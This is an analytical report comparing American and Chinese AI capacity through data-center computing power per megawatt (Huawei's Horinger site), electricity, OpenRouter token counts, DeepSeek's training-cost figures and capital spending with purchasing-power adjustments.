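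The table gives the estimates in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* for the site now and in early 2028, when Huawei should have finished two more buildings.

| | Now | Early 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 81,000 H100e | 141,000 H100e | +74% |
| IT power | 170 MW | 351 MW | +106% |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $13.3 billion | +108% |
| Computing power per megawatt | 476 H100e | 402 H100e | −16% |

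Horinger grows by about three-quarters in computing power but more than doubles in electrical power and cost. The difference comes from the last building, which will probably hold Ascend 950DTs. It adds 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or 274 H100e per megawatt. H100e probably understates this building's capacity because it doesn't count the 950DT's memory bandwidth.

Epoch AI estimates each site's cost by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, whichever chips the site uses, because nobody outside Huawei knows what Huawei paid. The dollar figures therefore aren't independent evidence, and the two-point difference between the cost and power rows comes from rounding.

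The computing power is uncertain as well. Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for the site today, the top of which equals the central estimate for 2028. Power figures can also refer either to a building's capacity or to the equipment installed in it. The cooling equipment on the four AI buildings could support 286 MW, but Epoch AI counts only 216 MW because about a quarter of the racks in the area are empty.

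### Computing power per megawatt

Assuming both power figures are for IT power, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e on 1.9 GW is about 916 H100e per megawatt, 1.9 times Horinger's 476. At an overhead of 1.4, Horinger's 170 MW becomes 238 MW of facility power, or about 340 H100e per megawatt. At an overhead of 1.3, OpenAI's 1.9 GW becomes about 2.5 GW, or about 700 H100e per megawatt, 2.1 times Horinger's.

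If OpenAI's 1.9 GW is already facility power, the estimate of its fleet falls to just over 1 million H100e and its advantage to about 1.6. Mixing IT power and facility power causes larger errors. An analyst who divides by IT power at Horinger and by facility power at OpenAI could put the advantage at only 1.2, and one who does the reverse would get 2.7.

Horinger isn't unusually inefficient. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another data center in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may be using, with 123,000 H100e on 221 MW, or 557 H100e per megawatt. That would reduce OpenAI's advantage to about 1.6 on IT power. This site also runs 910Cs, so the difference from Horinger probably has more to do with the estimates than with the chips.

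Computing power per watt is rising at OpenAI but is about to fall at Horinger. OpenAI had about 515 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2023, judging by Epoch AI's estimates, so its fleet has become about 1.33 times as efficient each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found nearly the same rate, 1.34 times a year, across large AI systems and attributed almost all of it to better chips. Measuring capacity in watts therefore understates OpenAI's growth and overstates Horinger's.

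Power also shrinks the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world, which SpaceX owns. Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW, or 7 times Horinger's IT power, and 1.475 million H100e, or 18 times its computing power. (Cottier and Bye put it at 14 times, using an older estimate for Colossus 2.)

Two American data centers rank differently by electricity than by computing power. Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW, against 824 MW at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. But Abilene has more computing power, with 1.02 million H100e against New Carlisle's 818,000, according to Epoch AI. New Carlisle runs Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's Blackwells.

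### Does cheap power decide the price of AI?

In *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, the economist Andy Xie (2026) argues that the price of electricity will decide the contest. He reasons that AI models are becoming interchangeable, like steel or aluminium, so companies will have to sell AI services at cost, and electricity is the main cost. The price of solar power in China fell to about 2 cents per kWh in 2025, although sending it from the western deserts to the eastern cities can double that.

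The Horinger figures don't support the claim that electricity is the main cost. At full load, with cooling, the site would use about 2.1 billion kWh a year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives a 2025 price of $56 per thousand kWh in some Chinese regions, which makes the yearly bill about $120 million. By Epoch AI's cost model, the servers and network cost $4.4 billion, or almost $900 million a year if Huawei replaces them after five years. Electricity would therefore cost about an eighth as much as the hardware each year, or about a fifth at China's average 2022 price.

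China's low electricity prices help Huawei mainly because its chips need so much power. A Chinese data center using them gets half as much computing power per megawatt as OpenAI does, so it needs electricity at half the American price to spend the same on power for each operation.

### When the grid is the limit

Power is the right unit for a company that can buy as many chips as it likes but can't get enough electricity to run them. A 100 MW connection can support about 118,000 H100e with the chips in Colossus 2, or 48,000 with those in Horinger. A company using Horinger's chips can't make up the difference by buying more of them, because it has no power to run them.

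American developers are getting close to this position. Each of Nvidia's current chips uses roughly 2.2 kW, including its share of the server, so the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia will make in 2026 need at least 13 GW of IT power. If 72% of them go to the United States, American data centers will need about 12 GW of facility power for one year's chips, more than three times what Huawei's whole output needs.

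The grid can't expand at that speed everywhere. Tian and Wen report IEA estimates that transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years to build and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. According to the news site Asianet Newsable, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 finds that planned data centers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and that companies will not build all of them. Denmark and Finland can import Nvidia's chips, so a forecast of their AI capacity should start from grid connections. But the same IEA report also cites shortages of chip packaging and memory, so chip supply still limits some construction outside China.

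The share of data-center connection requests that go unserved can make the American electricity shortage look worse than it is. Li cites an analysis by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which expects grid operators to serve only about 28% of these requests. But the requests total more than 1,000 GW, so 28% is about 280 GW, nearly fourteen times the combined facility power of all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Companies can also get power without the grid. Amazon, for example, is developing a site in Texas with its own 7.65 GW gas plant.

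### When electricity could put China ahead

China leads the United States by 2.4 to 1 in electricity but trails it by about 7 to 1 in AI computing power. The electricity ranking would become the right one only if China had plenty of chips and American companies ran short of power. Neither seems likely to happen fully before about 2030.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028 if Huawei can use only Chinese-made memory. Huawei's long-term plan for faster chips is LogicFolding, which stacks circuits in layers so that an older manufacturing process can fit more of them into the same area. The first Ascend chip to use it won't arrive until 2030.

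On the American side, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected in April 2025 that the leading system of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power. It judged that companies could probably find the chips and the money, but 9 GW is more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies might split a training run between several sites, which would make that run easier to power but would not reduce the country's total demand for electricity. China could therefore lead in the 2030s if its factories solve their problems with memory and manufacturing while American grids remain slow to expand. Musk's prediction is easier to defend because it has no date.

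If the United States allowed large sales of AI chips to China, China's electricity could matter sooner. The 3 million H200s in McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations analysis would need about 6 GW including cooling, around 2% of the generating capacity China plans to add in an average year, so China could power them far more easily than it could make them. China would still need seven or eight purchases of that size to match the current American stock, even if the United States added nothing in the meantime.

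## Tokens processed, and the Chinese overtaking on OpenRouter in 2026

Chips and electricity show how much AI a country could run, but not whose models people choose, so many analysts count tokens to measure that. In the week of 16 to 22 February 2026, Chinese models processed 5.16 trillion tokens on the service OpenRouter, compared with 2.7 trillion for American models. CGTN's *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage* (2026) presented this as a worldwide lead.

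OpenRouter lets software developers use models from dozens of companies through a single connection. It passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model and keeps about 5% of what the customer pays.

The Chinese lead has grown a lot since February. It was almost six to one by late November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The table's other rows come from Lv's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (2026) for March, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) for September, and Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026) for October.

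| Week in 2026 | Chinese models (trillion tokens) | US models (trillion tokens) | Chinese ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–22 February | 5.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 16–22 March | 7.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 7–13 September | 61.2 | 21.8 | 2.8 |
| 5–11 October | 86.7 | 19.0 | 4.6 |
| 16–22 November | 111.2 | 19.2 | 5.8 |

The Chinese lead was interrupted at first. Yicai counted the March week as the third in a row that Chinese models won and the November week as the thirtieth, so American models must have retaken the lead in the last week of February and again in late April.

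The March and November counts also cover only the nine most-used models. In the November week OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens, of which about 80 trillion, or 38%, went to models outside the top nine. Even if all of those models were American, China would still lead by 111 trillion tokens to 99 trillion, or 1.1 to 1. The real ratio is somewhere between that and the ratio for the top nine. In August the investor Minevich (2026), in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*, put the Chinese share of the whole platform at over 60% and the American share at about 30%, or roughly 2 to 1.

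### A small part of the traffic

OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through it. Yicai Global notes that this excludes the model companies' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, models that firms run on their own machines, and consumer apps. The ranking therefore misses most people who use ChatGPT or its Chinese rivals.

The daily totals below give an idea of how much is missing. The first Chinese national figure comes from TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) and the second from its *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). The blog post *China's AI Models Just Overtook the US in Usage* traces the first to Liu Liehong of China's National Data Administration. Google published its total in *I/O 2026* (2026).

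| | Trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|
| Chinese models on OpenRouter, February | 0.7 |
| US models on OpenRouter, February | 0.4 |
| All models on OpenRouter, late November | 36 |
| Google, all products, May | 103 |
| China, March | 140 |
| China, June | over 500 |

At its May rate, Google processed as many tokens in about 35 minutes as the entire Chinese lead in that February week. Its developer APIs alone handled 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 190 trillion a week, close to what all of OpenRouter handled in mid-November.

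These totals don't show who leads worldwide either, because they differ in scope. China's figure covers use in one country, while Google's covers one company's products everywhere. A world ranking would need matching totals from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. China's national figure is 3.6 times as high in June as in March, a rise so steep that some of it may come from a wider count.

But OpenRouter's ranking reflects more than China's large home market. According to the same blog post, 47% of OpenRouter's users are in the United States and only 6% are in China. Minevich reports that by mid-July Chinese models accounted for 58% of the tokens that American firms processed on the platform. The word "global" in the February headline was wrong, but developers on OpenRouter, many of them American, had started sending more text to Chinese models than to American ones.

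### What one token can be

Tokens differ in size between models because each model has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. (This also makes it hard to compare models' loss figures, which are averages per token.) OpenRouter takes its counts from each model supplier's own tokenizer, so the same text can count as more tokens for one model than for another.

If Chinese tokenizers cut a page into 600 tokens and American ones cut it into 500, dividing by 1.2 to correct for the difference would lower the Chinese figure for February from 5.16 trillion to 4.3 trillion, still far ahead of the American 2.7 trillion. To reverse the lead, the Chinese tokenizers would have to produce 1.9 times as many tokens from the same text in February, and 5.8 times as many in November. Differences that large aren't plausible for English text or computer code, so tokenizers could change the apparent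 size of the lead but could hardly reverse it.

Much larger differences come from what the tokens are for. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) finds that agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, sent 79% of the platform's tokens in November, up from 19% in December 2025. At each step, an agent typically sends the model everything that has happened so far. If each step adds *k* tokens, the model reads *k* tokens at the first step, 2*k* at the second, and so on, and after *n* steps it has read

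*k* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 tokens.

Agents on OpenRouter averaged 112 turns per conversation in October. By this formula, an agent reads about 6,300*k* tokens in a conversation of that length, of which only 112*k* are new. An agent that needs twice as many steps for the same job will read almost four times as many tokens. Agents sometimes shorten their history, so the true multiple is probably lower, but an inefficient model can still rise in the ranking by taking more steps.

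Model providers cache recently read text so that their chips don't have to process it again. On average, OpenRouter's customers pay nearly 8 times as much for a new input token as for a cached one, and 28 times as much for an output token. A million tokens from an agent might be 90% cached input, 9% new input and 1% output, while a million from a person chatting might be 70% new input and 30% output. At OpenRouter's average prices, the chat tokens cost about seven times as much as the agent's, although both add the same amount to the ranking.

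Reasoning tokens, which a model writes to itself before it answers, also count in full. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, used many more tokens than closed ones on simple knowledge questions. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so some of their volume probably comes from using more tokens for the same work. This can't directly explain much of their lead, because 99% of the tokens agents used in October were input.

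Free models can change token counts very quickly. Cheng (2026) reports in *China's cheap AI flood*, an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, that total volume on OpenRouter rose by about 150% in one week in July after Tencent and Nvidia each offered a model for free. Cheng adds that Chinese companies sell models at a loss to win customers for their cloud platforms. American companies can also offer models for free, and Nvidia's free model was one of the three American models in November's top nine.

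### From tokens to money

Revenue is the number of tokens sold times the price per token, so four times the tokens at a ninth of the price bring in four-ninths of the revenue, or 44%. There is some support for the figure of a ninth. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran each developer's best model through the same ten evaluations, and Vested Finance's *Can a Chinese Startup Tank the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs?* reports that this cost $4,811 for Anthropic's Claude and $544 for GLM, the model of the Chinese developer Z.ai, a ratio of 8.8.

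But converting OpenRouter's token volumes into spending requires prices per token, and $544 is the cost of a workload, which also depends on how many tokens GLM used. If GLM used twice as many tokens as Claude, its price per token was about an eighteenth of Claude's, and if it used half as many, between a quarter and a fifth.

The next table uses list prices per million output tokens from July 2026. Prices for the first three models come from Fortune (2026), and the price for DeepSeek V4 Flash comes from Cheng. The last column shows the revenue a model would bring in if it sold four times as many output tokens as Claude Opus 4.8, which cost $25 per million.

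| | Price per million output tokens | Revenue at 4 times the tokens of Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | 2.4 times as much |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.87 | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.28 | 4% |

A fourfold lead in tokens can therefore mean more than twice the revenue or almost none of it, depending on which Chinese models people use. They mostly use the cheap ones. In the November week, 103 trillion of the 111 trillion tokens processed by Chinese models went to four models named "Flash", a label companies use for their smaller and cheaper versions.

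The leader on OpenRouter changes when usage is measured in spending instead of tokens. Open-weight models processed 78% of the platform's tokens in the week of 23 November, but closed models received nearly three-quarters of the money, so a token from a closed model cost about ten times as much as one from an open-weight model. These figures are only a rough guide to the national split, because OpenRouter divides them by openness, not country, and Nvidia's open model is American. If the tenfold price gap also held between American and Chinese models, the Chinese lead of 5.8 to 1 in tokens would become an American lead of about 1.7 to 1 in dollars.

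A figure in Minevich's article makes the national ranking firmer, at least for the summer. Anthropic alone had about 12% of the tokens and roughly half of the spending. All other companies shared the other half, so Chinese models together can't have earned much more than Anthropic, even if OpenAI and Google earned nothing. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports a similar picture for November in software writing, the largest spending category, where Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of the money and the runner-up, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 10.1%.

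The case that American models led in revenue is a little weaker for the original February week. They needed to cost only 1.9 times as much per token as Chinese models to stay ahead. OpenRouter's data team told CNBC that Chinese open-weight models usually cost 60% to 90% less than the top American ones, which makes the top American models 2.5 to 10 times as expensive. But the most popular American model that week, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, isn't a top-priced model. The United States very probably led in revenue, though perhaps not by much.

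The money involved was small in any case. In early January, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.82 to $1.00 per million tokens, so the Chinese lead of 2.5 trillion tokens was worth at most $2.5 million. The whole platform was still modest in size in July, after months of fast growth. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates its yearly revenue at $140 million, which at a 5% fee means customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year.

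Dollars aren't a perfect measure of useful work either. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that an agent's repeated steps and failures affect the cost of a task more than the token price does. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds half the time, a finished task costs $2 on average, plus the cost of detecting the failures. Failed attempts also raise the token count.

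### Chinese models on American chips

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, so a token from a Chinese model may come from a non-Chinese company using non-Chinese chips. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2026) counted at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. American firms such as Together AI and Fireworks serve other Chinese models on American chips.

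China's lead on OpenRouter is therefore compatible with the American lead of about 9 to 1 in computing power. The American lead may even contribute to China's, because plentiful American hardware makes Chinese models cheap and easy to get.

The location of the chips also affects who gets paid. When an American company runs DeepSeek's model for an American customer, OpenRouter's ranking credits the tokens to China, but much of the money goes to the American company. Developers can ask for a share, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, requires companies that sell more than $20 million a year of the model's output to negotiate terms. Even so, Chinese models' share of OpenRouter spending overstates what Chinese companies earn there.

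For security-minded customers, the difference between where a model was developed and where it runs can decide whether they use it. Airbnb told CNBC that it makes limited use of Chinese open-weight models and sends those requests only to certified US-based providers.

### What the counts are good for

Token counts show that cost-conscious developers have adopted Chinese models quickly. Cheng notes that OpenRouter's users are more often independent developers and startups than large companies. Quartz (2026) reports that the startup Lindy moved all of its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, and that Lindy's chief executive, Flo Crivello, expected to save millions of dollars within months. Dataconomy quotes Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, as saying that Chinese open-weight models are especially common in agent work at American firms.

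Many of these firms still use American models for part of the work. Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, runs 1,400 agents on Z.ai's models, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's Fable plans the work, open-weight models carry it out, and an OpenAI model reviews the results. A company organized like this could easily send most of its tokens to Chinese models and most of its money to American ones. Atalan, an analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), also warns against reading the trend as a wholesale migration.

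Forecasters also use token totals to predict demand for AI, but the results depend heavily on whether demand means tokens or spending. Between early January and late November, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold, while spending grew 8.4-fold because the average price per token fell by 84%. At those rates, tokens grow tenfold in about 6 months and spending grows tenfold in a little over 11. A forecaster who used token growth to predict revenue would expect a tenfold increase in revenue about five months too early. Since October, weekly spending has fallen further behind token use.

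The growth rate can change sharply from year to year. Google's monthly total rose from 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024 to about 480 trillion a year later, a 49-fold increase. At that rate, it would have reached almost 24 quadrillion in May 2026, but it was 3.2 quadrillion. Google grew about sevenfold in that year, while OpenRouter's yearly volume grew 25-fold. Some of OpenRouter's growth probably came from customers who moved their requests there from other services, which doesn't increase global demand.

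Token growth is also a poor guide to how many chips companies will need. A cached token needs far less arithmetic than a new one, and a token from a small model needs less than one from a large model. Cached and small-model tokens have both grown as a share of the total, so demand for computing power has probably grown more slowly than demand for tokens. Long inputs, however, increase the computing power needed for each answer. A sounder forecast would split tokens by model and type, and estimate the computing power for each group.

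Token counts show the direction of demand better than its size. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (March 2026) reported that companies were spending more on AI in total even as token prices fell, so lower prices on a fixed budget don't fully explain the extra use. But some of the volume exists only because it is subsidized. If Chinese companies stopped selling at a loss and the free offers ended, token use could fall sharply while the number of tasks that customers are willing to pay for stayed about the same.

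## Dollars: training costs and capital spending

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model, and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and investors around the world sold technology stocks. According to CTV News, they worried that such low-cost systems could threaten Nvidia and other leading companies. Many people concluded that frontier AI had become cheap. DeepSeek's figure still seems accurate as the cost of one training run, but people compared it with American companies' total spending.

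DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million figure in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) by multiplying 2.788 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, equally fast but with slower links between chips. Pretraining, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million of the hours. DeepSeek used another 119,000 to teach the model to handle longer inputs and 5,000 for post-training. It stated that the total left out earlier research and test runs. The total also leaves out salaries. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers, so the $2 rent is a convention rather than what it paid.

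### Rebuilding the figure

An outsider can estimate the cost of a training run from the number of operations:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × 3,600) × rent per chip-hour.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Epoch AI counts six operations per token for each active weight, two to make a prediction and four to learn from the error. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H800 GPU can do about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. If it achieves 23% of that, the run takes 2.65 million GPU-hours and costs $5.3 million at $2 per GPU-hour, which matches DeepSeek's figure for pretraining.

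The match isn't independent proof, because Epoch AI calculated the 23% from DeepSeek's own hours. But 23% of peak speed is low, probably because V3's design requires chips to exchange a lot of data. At a third of peak speed, the same run would have cost only $3.7 million. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and concluded that DeepSeek's numbers were, if anything, high for a model of this kind.

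A training cost estimate depends on the price per chip-hour as much as on the number of hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that training DeepSeek's V3 would take 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's own total, but cost only $2.9 million. That implies a rent of about $1.16 an hour. Estimates that nearly agree on chip-hours can therefore differ by a factor of two in dollars.

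The cost also depends on which hours are counted. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) gives the budget of a small AI-assisted biology project, also at $2 an hour, close to the median on-demand price of its chips in 2026. The budget counts only the 2,020 hours in which chips were working. On average only three of the machine's eight chips were busy, so counting all eight for the whole time the researchers held the machine would have given roughly 5,700 hours and nearly tripled the cost. DeepSeek's figure similarly leaves out any time its chips stood idle before and after the run.

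### From one run to a whole company

Each row of the table covers a wider range of costs than the one before. The experiments row assumes that DeepSeek's final runs took the same share of its research computing as OpenAI's did in 2024. The salaries row assumes average pay of $300,000.

| What the count includes | Cost | Multiple of DeepSeek's figure |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final run | $5.6 million | 1 |
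| Plus R1's final training | $5.9 million | 1.05 |
| Plus experiments | $59 million | 11 |
| Plus a year's pay for 150 people | $104 million | 19 |
| Instead, all the AI chips DeepSeek had bought | over $500 million | over 90 |
| Instead, all its servers and the cost of running them | $2.54 billion | 460 |

The R1 row comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours and then for another 80, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

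Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final runs of models it released. This estimate covers one company in one year, and DeepSeek may well have spent a larger share on final runs. Epoch AI points out that a company that learns from the leaders which ideas work can repeat their results for a fraction of the original cost. But DeepSeek had to develop some ideas itself, including a method that reduces the memory a model needs while answering, which took a team several months.

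The other rows rely on estimates by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis article. They estimated that DeepSeek had about 150 staff and offered promising candidates over $1.3 million. If everyone earned that much, salaries would total about $195 million a year. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips, and estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million.

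The last two rows count the price of buying the chips instead of renting them, so adding them to the other rows would count the chips twice. Most of that money isn't a cost of V3 either, because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it, and the two companies also used them for trading, serving users and later models. The 2,048 chips in the V3 run would have cost about $61 million at the H100's 2023 price, but the run needed them for less than two months.

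Copying V3 from its published recipe would cost about $6 million. Inventing it probably cost closer to $100 million, though the total could be much higher or lower depending on the experiments. A new company that wants to compete with DeepSeek needs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, because it has to get the chips first.

### What people compared in January 2025

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written a few weeks after the release, put V3's cost at a fiftieth of that of comparable models. The ratio depends almost entirely on what stands on the American side:

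- OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost about 900 times as much as V3's final run.
- OpenAI's final runs alone cost about 90 times as much, but they produced several models, including the very large GPT-4.5.
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which V3 roughly matched on tests, cost tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Patel and colleagues. That is perhaps 4 to 16 times as much.
- OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from August 2025, took 2.1 million H100-hours, by the figures in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). At $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, a quarter less than V3.

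Of the four comparisons, the one with Claude is the fairest for January 2025, and it leaves DeepSeek with a real cost advantage. Part of that advantage comes from timing, because better algorithms keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that this cost falls fourfold each year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that it is tenfold. DeepSeek's V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o, the OpenAI model people most often compared it with. At those rates, the cost would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.8 over seven months.

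DeepSeek's low prices also made its models seem cheap to build. It charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a model with similar test scores. Epoch AI thought most of that gap came from OpenAI's profit margin, so the gap is weak evidence of what either model cost to build.

People kept making this mistake after the panic over DeepSeek. In September 2025, when DeepSeek published R1's training cost, ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 with Amodei's forecast of models costing $100 billion and judged the forecast "completely shot down". The $294,000 covers only the last stage of one model's training, while the forecast is for the whole cost of a future, much larger model. ITPro did mention the $6 million for the underlying model, but that figure covers only the final training run. In July 2026 TechRadar was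 still running headlines such as *China's up to 100x cost advantage is reshaping the AI race* (Diadko, 2026).

### What DeepSeek has spent since

R1's published cost settled an argument about how much DeepSeek had spent on training it. In January 2025 Epoch AI had guessed that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was hiding a large amount of computing. The published figure was less than a third of Epoch AI's guess. As Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted, this was on top of the roughly $6 million spent on V3, and it excluded earlier experiments on a smaller model.

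The size of DeepSeek's chip fleet is disputed. Patel and colleagues estimated about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation: 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and, apparently, slower H20s for the rest. That fleet comes to about 24,000 H100e using ChinaTalk's conversion for the H20. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reported on minutes of a mid-2026 investor meeting at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put the fleet at the equivalent of about 20,000 chips of that generation, most of them only two months old. If so, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before the spring. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes, and Liang has a reason to stress how few chips DeepSeek has because he is raising money to buy more. Patel and colleagues' estimate may also include chips that belong to High-Flyer.

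According to the same minutes, the largest American models use about 800 billion active weights, and DeepSeek could not afford to train one that size even if it spent its whole first funding round, more than $7 billion, on computing. Under the method DeepSeek used to calculate V3's cost, training a model that size on the same amount of text would take about 22 times as many operations as V3 and cost roughly $120 million. Liang must therefore have been counting much more than DeepSeek counted for V3, presumably including more text, many experiments and the purchase of the chips.

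DeepSeek now raises money on that scale. Fortune (2026) reported that it suspended a second funding round in July, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports about the meeting. The round went ahead in October and raised nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) listed the round's purposes as model training, computing infrastructure and hiring. The two rounds total about $23 billion, roughly 4,000 times the training cost figure that made frontier AI look cheap.

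### American and Chinese capital spending

Capital spending is a much broader measure than the cost of a training run because it covers all the data centers and equipment a company buys. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140 to $165 billion in 2026, up from about $65 billion in 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). It expects the six largest American cloud companies to spend more than $785 billion. At market exchange rates, the United States leads by about 5 to 1. The ratio was similar in the quarter that ended in June, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $107.9 billion, 5.5 times the roughly $19.5 billion that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent.

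A single company's plans can substantially change the Chinese total. In December 2025, Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* reported a plan to spend about $24 billion, half of it on AI chips. By May, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was considering as much as $70 billion. The difference is almost a third of the total Moody's expects for China. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reports that Moody's cited the higher number, so the Moody's forecast probably allows for it.

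The ratio can also change with which companies and kinds of spending are counted. Aberdeen Investments' *Who’s winning the AI race?* puts spending since 2022 at $865 billion for American companies and $67 billion for Chinese ones, or 13 to 1. But Moody's puts Chinese companies' spending at nearly $67 billion in 2025 alone, so the Aberdeen figure must cover far fewer companies or kinds of spending. Aberdeen warns that the true total is hard to track because state-backed telecoms and many smaller firms also build data centers in China.

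### What PPP should adjust

Adjusting for purchasing power parity (PPP) makes sense only for things with local prices. Land and construction are cheaper in China, which Moody's gives as a reason Chinese data centers cost less per megawatt. Wages for the people who build and maintain the sites are also lower. Nvidia's chips have a world price, so PPP shouldn't apply to them.

PPP rates are harder to apply to researchers' wages. The Low Down published a translated transcript, also unconfirmed, in which Liang told investors that high-quality data annotation costs the same in China as in the United States. The million-dollar offers that Patel and colleagues describe suggest that top researchers in China are expensive too. A PPP rate based on the prices of local services such as haircuts would overstate how many of them a Chinese budget can hire. Electricity is mostly a running cost, so it hardly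 appears in capital spending, and analysts can compare its price per kilowatt-hour directly.

Suppose Chinese companies spend $150 billion in 2026, half of it on chips, as in ByteDance's December plan. Suppose also that 20% goes on other equipment at world prices and 30% on construction, land and local labor, which cost half as much in China as in the United States. The table compares the result with the American $785 billion.

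| Billions of dollars | Market exchange rate | PPP for local costs only | PPP for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Other equipment | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Construction, land and local labor | 45 | 90 | 90 |
| Total for China | 150 | 195 | 300 |
| US ÷ China | 5.2 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

Adjusting all spending for local prices halves the American lead, but it treats Nvidia's chips as if they cost half as much in Shanghai. Adjusting only the local costs, assumed to be 30% of Chinese spending, leaves a lead of 4 to 1. The local share could be much smaller. NextFin News reports that Tencent paid out about 59.3 billion yuan for capital spending in the second quarter, of which roughly 51.4 billion, or 87%, was prepayment for computing power. If the same percentage held for every Chinese company, the lead would be at least 4.6 to 1.

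Adjusting for purchasing power parity can't plausibly reverse the ranking of the American and Chinese budgets. If 30% of the Chinese budget goes to local construction, land and labor, those would have to cost a fifteenth of what they cost in the United States for the two budgets to be equal.

### What the chip money buys

Converting the chip budget into computing power moves the ratio the other way, and by more. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's prices, a dollar buys about 3.4 times as much peak speed in Nvidia's B300 as in Huawei's Ascend 950DT. If American companies also put half of their budget into chips and bought only B300s, while Chinese companies bought only 950DTs, the American lead of 5.2 to 1 in dollars would become about 18 to 1 in computing power.

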